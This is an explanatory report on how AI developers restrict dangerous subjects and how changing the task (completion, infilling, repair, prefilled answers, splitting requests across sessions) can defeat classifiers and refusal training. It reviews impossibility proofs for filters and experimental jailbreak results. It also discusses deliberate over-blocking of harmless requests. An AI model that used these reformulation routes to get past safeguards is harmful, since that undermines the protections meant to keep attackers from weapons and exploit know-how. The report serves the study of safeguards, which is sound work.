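# Completion, Repair and Reconstruction Tasks as a Test of Topic-Based Restrictions on AI Models

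## How developers restrict a subject, and what changes when the task changes

A topic-based restriction is a rule or filter that blocks requests to an AI model based on their apparent subject. Developers of large language models apply such restrictions mainly to offensive cybersecurity and to biological and chemical weapons, where a model good enough to help a specialist could also help an attacker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 under restrictions of this kind in June 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra a few months later.

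Task reformulation means asking for the same underlying knowledge through a different kind of task. A person who could ask a question outright might instead give the model half a text to complete or a broken program to fix. A restriction tied to the subject or wording of a request may fail when the task changes. How likely it is to fail depends partly on where the developer has put it.

### The layers

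The earliest way to restrict a subject is to filter material on it out of the training data. Unlearning comes later and changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Because both methods act on what the model knows, they should in principle depend least on how a user phrases a request. Developers have made little progress with them in cybersecurity, however. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers, lists unlearning among techniques that are still largely experimental and not widely used against offensive cyber capabilities. A model that had never learned how software fails would also be poor at fixing it.

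Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests about a subject without removing its knowledge of that subject. Developers first train the model on sample answers, some of them refusals. Human or AI raters then compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. In a variant called safe-completion training, the model learns to give the harmless part of an answer, such as how a class of attack works in general, and to withhold operational detail. The Frontier Model Forum says the weakness of all these methods is that they change "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". Whether the model declines a new request therefore depends on how well its training carries over from the requests it was trained on.

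A safety classifier is a separate AI system, or a detector reading the model's internal activity, that flags or blocks what passes between user and model. Some classifiers check the request, some check the output, and exchange classifiers check the output together with the request that led to it. OpenAI uses several together. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, detectors on GPT-5.6's internal activity can pause an answer midway while a second check determines whether it continues. A fast classifier also picks out conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model then examines them. The fast classifier filters purely by subject, but it only selects which conversations the reasoning model examines.

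A blocked request may still get a response. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Access limits restrict who can use a model. The clearest case is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave the public the version with strong safeguards and gave a small number of vetted partners the version with fewer, for defensive work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that vetting can fail because people can fake credentials or change employers, and insiders can become malicious. Small organisations may also lack the staff to pass a strict check. Developers also monitor accounts over time, which can reveal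 a pattern that no single request shows, though manual review is slow.

Developers generally combine these layers and call this defence in depth. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### What a restriction tracks

Two classifiers in the same position can differ in whether they respond to the subject of a request, the type of task, the content of the output or the user's purpose. Much confusion about whether a safeguard "works" comes from failing to distinguish these four.

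Anthropic first restricted biology on Fable 5 by subject. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so even someone asking what a blood test meant was sent to a weaker model. The reason was dual use, meaning that the same biological capability can be useful for both medicine and weapons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making live vaccines likewise requires growing the pathogen. A filter based only on subject cannot distinguish these projects from harmful work that resembles them, and Anthropic accepted that it would block both.

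OpenAI restricts Astra by type of task. The public version reviews code for security and patches flaws, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw can be abused. A request for a patch and a request for an exploit can concern the same flaw in the same software. OpenAI had already moved in this direction with an earlier model. Its safety report *GPT-5.6* describes safeguards meant to make malicious use at scale harder while leaving room for the daily work of securing systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would also stop some legitimate work on vulnerabilities.

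A restriction by output depends on what the answer contains, regardless of how the user asked. Purpose is the hardest of the four to track, because the text of a request seldom reveals it. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may type exactly what a criminal types. The deciding question for such work is, in Anthropic's words, "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier reading a single exchange can rarely determine this, so developers consider purpose mostly through access programmes.

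Published rules mix all four. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Neither the task nor the subject alone determines the category. Debugging is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited, while taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities is also benign. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other available tools could find it and high-risk if they could not, which cannot be determined from the request itself.

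### One fact, five tasks

Five types of task recur in the evidence on reformulation. Completion continues a text or program from its beginning, as when a model finishes a letter from its first paragraph. Infilling supplies a missing part when the user gives the text before and after it, such as the rising step in a bread recipe that skips from kneading to baking. Repair corrects a flawed text or program, such as an invoicing program that adds a discount where it should subtract one. Diffing compares two versions to see what changed and why, as lawyers do with drafts of a contract. Reconstruction recovers a whole from fragments or from an altered version, as when someone pieces together a torn letter.

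All five can draw on a single piece of knowledge. Take the rule for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius: subtract 32, then multiply by five-ninths.

| Task | What the user supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Only the question | The rule |
| Completion | A program that reads a Fahrenheit temperature and then breaks off | The rest of the program, including the conversion |
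| Infilling | The line that reads the temperature and the line that prints the result, with a gap between them | The conversion line |
| Repair | A program that multiplies first and subtracts afterwards, so that boiling water (212°F) comes out at about 86°C | A program with the steps in the right order, which gives 100°C |
| Diffing | The faulty program and the correct one | An explanation that the order changed, and why that matters |
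| Reconstruction | The lines of the correct program, shuffled | The lines in working order |

Suppose a developer wanted to keep this rule from users. Completely removing it from the model's knowledge would affect every row. Training the model to refuse the direct question might not carry over to the other rows, and this would have to be tested. A classifier on requests has plenty of evidence in the first row but much less in the repair, where the user may ask only why the program prints the wrong number. A classifier on outputs would detect the correct formula in most of the answers, including the answer to a pupil who already had the formula and wanted the program tidied.

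### Transforming what the user has, adding what the user lacks

That pupil is the difficult case for any test based on output alone. If a user pastes in a correct conversion program and asks for it in another programming language, the reply contains the full rule, but the user learns nothing about temperature because the model only transforms what they supplied. In the repair above, the user had the right numbers in the wrong order. The model added the correct order, although most of the text in its reply came from the user.

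Each of the five task types can fall on either side of this distinction. Correcting the spelling in a program's comments and correcting its formula are both repairs, but only the second adds knowledge of the subject. Diffing may add very little if the user understands both versions and wants a list of changed lines, or a great deal if the user cannot see why one version works. The type of task is therefore a poor guide to how much the model gives away, which has to be judged by comparing the output with what the user already knew or provided.

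In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained one model to find attacks on other models, which were trained at the same time to resist. Part of the training covered jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The researchers used a rubric to score how close the defending model's output came to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker's reward rose with the score.

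Scoring only the output lets an attacker earn a high score by supplying disallowed material and asking for a translation. Wallace and colleagues therefore discarded attacks that already contained disallowed content and asked only for a superficial transformation, because these do not give the user "materially new information". They also discarded attacks that did not look like a plausible conversation. Both rules define what counts as a success in training, not what a released model may say. The first is still a useful test for any claim that a change of task has defeated a restriction, because if the harmful part of the answer was already in the request, the result is weak evidence that the model supplied any harmful information of its own.

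OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version, which let models transform user-supplied material in a "restricted" class that included hazardous information. Models could not transform sexual content involving minors, the only "prohibited" class. That difference makes sense if restricted material does harm through what a reader learns from it, while prohibited material is harmful simply because it exists. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the texts and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, though he was judging the document as a whole rather than this rule.

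The distinction is harder to apply in some cases. How much a translation adds, from nothing to nearly everything, depends on whether the user can read the original. Assembling scattered public facts may give a user something that no single fact contained. Security patches raise the same problem in a commercially important form. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from seeing a patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. Even if all the input is public, the exploit is new, and producing it takes work beyond what the patch contains.

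Developers also use different baselines. The GPT-Red rule measures what the model adds to the user's own message. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks measures capability gain, which is what the user can do with the output beyond what other available tools already allow. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding the flaw before anyone else could, the gain would have been serious. The same output today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. An answer can therefore be entirely new to the user and still score zero if other tools already provide it.

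### False positives, missed cases and the safety margin

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks the request. Any threshold produces both false positives, which are legitimate requests that the system blocks, and missed cases, which are harmful requests that it lets through.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives each of 1,000 requests on a restricted subject a score from 0 to 100. Of these requests, 950 are harmless and 50 are harmful.

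| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 700 | 1 |
| 30 to 49 | 150 | 4 |
| 50 to 69 | 70 | 10 |
| 70 and above | 30 | 35 |

With the threshold at 70, the system blocks 30 harmless requests and misses 15 harmful ones. At 50, it blocks 100 harmless requests and misses 5 harmful ones. At 30, it blocks 250 harmless requests, more than a quarter of all the harmless ones, and misses 1 harmful one. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 therefore blocks 7 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught, and lowering it from 50 to 30 blocks 37.5 more. If harmful requests were a hundred times rarer, as they might well be on a service with millions of users, that second step would block 3,750 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught.

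Anthropic calls the band from 30 to 49 a safety margin. Requests in this band are probably harmless, but the developer blocks them deliberately so that fewer harmful ones get through. In this example, 150 of the 154 requests in the band are innocent. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin on Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users, and argued that this was necessary to make the model's other abilities widely available. Much of the margin consists of low-risk dual-use requests, many of which Anthropic expects to allow, though it still blocks a large fraction of them.

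A margin also gives some protection against rewording. Suppose a harmful request scores 75 in its plain form and changing the task lowers the score to 60. A threshold of 70 would now let it pass, but a threshold of 50 would still stop it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, saying that many of them get a user only into the margin. But if changing the task lowered the score to 25, the request would pass even the strictest threshold in the example, and lowering that threshold enough to stop it would block most of the 700 harmless requests at the bottom of the table.

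Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both by giving harmless and harmful requests scores that are further apart. Anthropic tried this with biology in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, describing the benign uses in detail, and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. The company gave no figure for missed cases, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic offers professionals in those fields vetted access, which depends on who is asking.

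## What formal arguments say about filtering by content

It is partly a mathematical question whether any classifier could avoid all false positives and all missed cases. Since 2023, several research groups have proved limits on what filters can do, but their proofs rest on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

### Deciding what an output means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship as a rule that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The rule can be syntactic, restricting a text's form (such as a ban on certain words), or semantic, restricting its meaning (such as a ban on instructions for an illegal act).

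The first argument concerns semantic rules for programs, which judge a program by what it does when it runs. If a model can write programs, and the developer permits some behaviours and forbids others, then Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

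Suppose the rule forbids programs that ring a bell. A program might carry out a long calculation and ring the bell only if the calculation ends. Classifying this program requires determining whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Running the program does not settle the question, because a program that has run for a year without ringing the bell might still ring it the next day. Repairing a program raises the same difficulty as writing one from scratch, since in both cases the filter has to classify the finished program by its behaviour.

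Real models write texts of limited length for computers with limited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to such systems. They argue that judging what a program does is still hard in practice, and cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a perfect filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They show that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can determine whether any given output is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, meaning no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted ones. If output length is capped, there are finitely many forbidden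 outputs, so a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. However, no general procedure can produce that filter from the cap, and the theorem gives no estimate of the resources it would need.

Researchers disagree about how much reassurance the cap offers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) agrees with earlier work that exact evaluation is possible for restricted models with inputs of fixed length. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) counters that developers now connect models to tools. A language model alone does a finite amount of computation for each word, but one with an external memory can in principle perform any computation. Amer and colleagues accept this, but point out that a system that can compute anything may still be unable to output every text that an impossibility proof needs.

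For a developer, the larger gap is that the theorem counts errors but does not measure how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted output. It passes the permitted texts on a long enough list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. But attackers choose what they ask for, so good average accuracy does not limit the damage they do. The expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that are hostile, times the chance that a hostile use succeeds, times the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, one hostile use in 20 succeeds and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. The proof does not provide these three numbers, so a developer has to estimate them.

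Filters can enforce a policy very well when it is easy to decide whether a reply violates it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that checked each reply for a fixed list of secret values. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. A filter for dangerous biology can't work this way, because nobody can list everything it would have to block.

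Rules about actions can also be easy to enforce. In the bell example, a monitor can watch the program run and stop it just before it rings the bell, without having to predict anything. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is perfect if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. This kind of monitor suits an AI agent working inside a company's own systems, but it does not help when the harm comes from a person acting on the model's text somewhere else.

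Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem holds even when output length is capped. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible form the user specifies, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden when rewritten if the reader can reverse the change. It also assumes that the filter has no information about which changes the reader can reverse. Any output might then be a forbidden text in another form, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. Amer and colleagues reach a different result for capped outputs because they treat the policy as a fixed set of texts that doesn't depend on what the reader knows.

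These assumptions are demanding. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they transform text, so disguising an answer can degrade it. Red-team trials of safety classifiers have measured this loss. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the theorem would not cover a method that checks the user's input together with the output. Exchange classifiers do this, which gives them a theoretical advantage over filters that check only the output.

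### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

Even a perfect filter for single outputs would not solve the problem of composition. Glukhov and colleagues argue that any complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. If each part is permitted and the user asks for each in a separate conversation, the filter never checks the whole text. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These are different questions, not rewordings of one another, but their answers all serve the same project.

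The argument assumes that the user knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that outputs single letters. It gives its users the parts of every possible text, but a user who knows the right order already knows the text. Composition is therefore a threat only where the parts, or the way to join them, give the user knowledge they lacked. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that splitting a question made results worse when the model would have answered the whole question directly. Splitting is still useful to someone whom the model would refuse, and real attackers have split their requests.

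### Measuring what permitted answers reveal

How much a part adds depends on what the reader already believed. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned this into a measurement. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a forbidden text, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question and does not need any single reply to be forbidden. If *p*₀ is the reader's belief in the correct answer before the exchange and *p*₁ the belief afterwards, then:

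leakage = *p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. The logarithm reflects the factor by which the belief has grown, and multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to growth that ends near certainty. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as about 2.85 bits of leakage and the second as only 0.03.

Suppose Ana has booked a surprise trip for Ben and told their shared AI assistant not to reveal the city. Ben knows it is one of eight cities and thinks them equally likely. He asks whether he needs to change money, whether he needs a plug adapter and whether he needs a warm coat. Each combination of answers fits exactly one of the eight cities.

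| Answers Ben has | Cities left | Belief in the right city | Leakage since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| Money | 4 | 25% | 0.25 bits |
| Money and adapter | 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Money, adapter and coat | 1 | 100% | 3 bits |

Each of these answers would leak 0.25 bits if Ben had asked nothing else. Together they leak 3 bits, the whole secret, which is four times the sum of the separate figures. The answer about the coat is the most damaging because Ben already has two clues when he receives it, and to someone with those clues it leaks 1 bit by itself.

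A developer who wants a guarantee must therefore limit the leakage for the best-informed reader it has in mind. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a safeguard keeps each answer's expected leakage below such a limit, the total leakage over several separate answers is at most the limit times the number of answers, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. A limit of 1 bit per answer would allow 3 bits over Ben's three questions, so it would not protect Ana's secret at all.

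A system can meet a stricter leakage limit by answering only a random share of requests, equal to the limit divided by the worst-case leakage. If the worst answer leaks 1 bit and the limit is 0.1 bits, the system answers one request in ten and returns nothing useful to the rest. By the theorem, the value to honest users falls in the same proportion, so a traveller who only wants to know what to pack gets a tenth of the help on average.

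This safeguard is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any safeguard that meets the limit, an honest user can learn at most the limit plus an allowance. The allowance is larger when the user's question has less to do with the forbidden one. Such safeguards therefore mainly hinder people whose work is close to the restricted subject, such as virologists and toxicologists using Fable 5. Someone asking about a blood test has much less to lose.

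This is hard to apply because a developer does not know what its users believe. A service with millions of users would have to assume a worst case, which makes the guarantee harder to provide. Glukhov and colleagues could measure both probabilities directly in their experiments because they used a second language model as the reader and multiple-choice questions as the forbidden knowledge. Harmless-looking subquestions leaked more in these experiments than an established jailbreak method did. Belief is also different from ability, since a person can pick the right option in a test and be unable to do the work. And the formula measures the change from what the reader believed beforehand, not from what they could have found with other tools, so it can show a large leak where Anthropic's measure of capability gain would show none.

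Reducing leakage can be worthwhile even without a guarantee. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which uses a related measure of information, shows that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the amount of information each reply leaks. Cutting the leakage per reply to a tenth makes that minimum ten times larger and gives a monitor more requests to notice.

### Watching many requests at once

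If the assistant considers Ben's questions together, it can stop before answering the third. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a service cannot tell whose answers will be combined. It gives a hypothetical defender the complete history of requests, an exact record of which requests the service can link to one another, unlimited computation and perfect knowledge of what each answer provides. The only thing the defender does not know is whether separate users share their answers elsewhere.

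This defender cannot distinguish three strangers asking about money, adapters and coats from three friends helping Ben, so it must treat both groups alike. Reading the model's draft answers or internal activity does not help, because the model computes them from the same requests.

Sun and colleagues derive the lowest achievable rate of attack success when attackers get one attempt and their requests look just like honest requests for the same information. That rate is 1 − *B*/*D*, where *B* is the expected number of honest requests that the defender blocks and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In a test set of 91 tasks with 365 parts, and one honest request for each part, *D* was 91. Stopping every attack therefore meant blocking about 25% of the honest requests, and blocking half as many would stop at most half the attacks.

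The trade-off becomes far better if honest users return through accounts the service recognises while attackers use new ones. It becomes far worse if attackers can retry without limit, because their chance of success then approaches certainty at any low rate of blocking. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers. However, their attacker is as idealised as their defender. A real attacker may reuse an account or ask for something no honest user wants.

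Liao and colleagues add a theorem that compares a model with an ideal one that has learned everything that can be learned from the same training data. The risk that *k* answers combine into something forbidden differs between the two models by at most √(*k*Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers fall short of the ideal. For five answers, this bound is 50 percentage points when the excess loss is 0.1 and 5 percentage points when it is 0.001.

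Better models therefore come closer to the ideal model's risk, whether that risk is high or low. The theorem predicts no increase in risk where the training data lack the ingredients for the forbidden result, which is an argument for data filtering. Refusals can also lower the risk, but a model may then refuse questions that look harmless. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Chat was less harmful than the other models, and it flatly refused 11% of such subquestions.

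### Filters much weaker than the model

The defender that Sun and colleagues imagined had unlimited computation. Real filters have to be cheap and fast, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this carries a risk of its own. Their main theorem, on filters that read the user's prompt, has four premises:

- The model is powerful, and some prompts lead it to produce harmful outputs.
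- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Its developers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals in use.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Without this condition, a filter could succeed by blocking everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation. Cryptographers commonly make this assumption.

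The conclusion is that for any such source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The theorem's words "there exist a model" leave open whether Fable 5 or Astra is such a model, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one in their proof "may exhibit contrived behavior". In response, they cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that had once seemed equally contrived. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that an outside body may have to filter models it cannot inspect. Such a body needs a filter that works for every model, and one counterexample is enough to rule that out. A developer filtering its own model needs only one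 that works for that model. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem.

The theorem also does not apply if the filter is as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer could then use the filter in place of the model, and that someone would still have to align the filter. A developer can partly answer this objection by training a copy of a model only to judge requests. Cost and delay are greater obstacles. Ball and colleagues note in the conference version that Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter model, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might guard. On GPT-5.6, a disguised request that fools OpenAI's fast classifier reaches the slower reasoning model behind it only if detectors on GPT-5.6's internal activity catch the request.

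Those detectors are outside the theorem, which covers only filters without access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for such detectors because external filters miss what happens inside the model. They can also reuse computation the model has already done, so they may need little of their own. However, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a model can have harmful behaviour whose triggers no efficient detector can predict, even from the model's internal activity. This proof, too, shows only that such a model can exist and doesn't estimate how likely one is.

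Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that read a model's output, and it holds even if the filter is stronger than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) later restated the result in a more general framework. The result assumes that judging the harm can take far more computation than the filter has, as when the consequences appear only in the long run. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Much restricted technical content is closer to this easy case, because an expert can recognise a working set of instructions by reading it, but a new combination of harmless-looking facts is closer to the hard case.

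Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem supports the narrower claim that an external filter that uses much less computation than the model cannot be guaranteed to work for every model. It also assumes that the model handles a disguised request as well as a plain one. A real model may misread the disguise or answer badly, so experiments are needed to measure how often disguising a request succeeds and how useful the resulting answers are.

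## Experiments that change the form of a request and measure refusals

The most direct way to measure how much a restriction depends on the form of a request is to change the form, keep the purpose fixed and count how often the model still refuses. Most published experiments of this kind change the wording or language. Fewer change the task, and only some of those hold everything else constant.

### The same request in other words

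Safety benchmarks usually put each harmful request to a model once, in plain English. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested 370 requests from two public benchmarks in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The requests covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. They prepared every version in advance, so all the models received identical text. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind current models.

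A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each response refused the request and whether it gave "operationally useful harmful content", which counted as unsafe. A human annotator labelled 185 of the responses without seeing Claude's labels. The annotator and Claude agreed on which responses were unsafe with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

No single form drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Averaged over the five models, each form had a refusal rate of 75% to 82% and an unsafe rate of 8% to 13%. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original. Six showed statistically significant differences, and in most of those the reworded form produced fewer unsafe answers. The only significant increase in unsafe answers was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%.

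However, the requests that produced unsafe answers differed from form to form. The fourth column below counts a request if at least one of its five forms produced an unsafe answer.

| Model | Unsafe, original form | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
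| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

Five attempts could produce more unsafe answers than one even if wording made no difference. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, so the increase came from the wording. However, the different forms often succeeded on the same requests. If their successes had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have produced an unsafe answer in at least one form, depending on the model.

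The last column comes from the same experiment on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are not. Between 6% and 18% of these were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other. Rewording therefore produced errors in both directions at similar rates. That looks more like general instability than a weakness specific to safety, although the harmless and harmful prompts covered different subjects.

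A developer who tests a restriction with only one wording per request will therefore tend to underestimate both its missed cases and its false positives. On average, testing one form found 53% of the requests that got through in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of forms, three of which relied on the same translation software. All five forms also keep the same task, in which the user asks for something outright.

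### Other tasks and other interfaces

*RMCBench* (2024), an early benchmark of malicious code requests, varied the task. Models refused 40.36% of requests in plain language but only 11.52% of requests that came with malicious code to complete or translate. They refused 15.36% of the completions and 7.29% of the translations. The low refusal rate for translation is less alarming than it looks, because the user already has the program being translated. The comparison with plain-language requests is also loose, since the code requests contained material that the others did not.

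In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) cite their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models. The models almost always refused to explain a harmful technique, but they refused matched requests for working code less often. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If working code helps an attacker more than an explanation does, the models refused the less dangerous request more often.

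The cleanest comparison changes only the interface. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including DeepSeek V3.2, which has both a chat interface and an infilling interface. They sent DeepSeek V3.2 the same undisguised harmful requests through both. A judge model rated 1.73% of the responses unsafe in the chat interface and 40.58% in the infilling interface.

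Some services also let users write the beginning of the model's answer, for example to set its format, and the model continues from there. Li and colleagues placed the same misleading text either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the model's answer. Placing it in the user's message raised the open models' average rate of unsafe answers by 5.0 percentage points when they answered immediately and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Placing it at the beginning of the answer raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively.

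Commercial models differed widely when the user wrote the beginning of the answer. The unsafe rate of Gemini 3 Pro rose from 1.54% to 75.77%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 1.92% to 3.46% and that of GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.19%. Claude's low rate is more informative than GPT-5.2's because Claude's service officially supported user-written beginnings at the time. Li and colleagues adapted the same message structure for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's system may not have treated the supplied text as the start of the model's own answer. All these models are now at least a year old.

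Li and colleagues describe completion interfaces and user-written beginnings as significant security vulnerabilities, and they urge providers to build safeguards into the architecture and deployment of their services. They recommend checking requests, monitoring text as the model generates it and intervening where necessary. They also want developers to make safety an explicit objective in every later stage of training, because models that learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning often became less safe. Providers with several interfaces would also have to test each one, since DeepSeek's chat results did not predict its infilling results.

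### Why refusals are uneven

One proposed cause is that refusal training covers some formats better than others (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023). A model learns its general abilities from a huge variety of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can handle requests in formats in which it never learned to refuse.

DeepSeek's infilling result fits this explanation. Li and colleagues offer a more specific version for cases where the user writes the beginning of the model's answer. A chat model's input contains hidden markers that separate the user's message from the answer. Safety training teaches the model to check the text before the marker that opens the answer, but seldom to check for harmful text after it. The model therefore continues such text as if it had generated it.

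If uneven coverage is the cause, training on a neglected format should close the gap. Translation may be an example. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that translating a harmful request often got models to comply, but Zhou and colleagues found no consistent effect in the later models they tested. They attribute the difference partly to better safety training and partly to their stricter method, since the earlier studies did not check whether a translated request kept its meaning.

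The other proposed cause is that refusals depend heavily on the first words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few words of their answers. A refusal follows if the answer opens with an apology, but after any other opening the model continues much as it would have without safety training.

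Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If *p*(*w*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next word *w*, and *q*(*w*) is the probability that the original model gives to it, then:

divergence = Σ *p*(*w*) × log₂(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

The sum runs over all possible next words. Suppose an answer can start with only two words, "Sorry" or "Sure". The safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and the original model gives it 10%, so the divergence is about 2.5 bits. If both models give the same probabilities twenty words later, the divergence there is zero, meaning safety training has not changed the model's predictions at that point.

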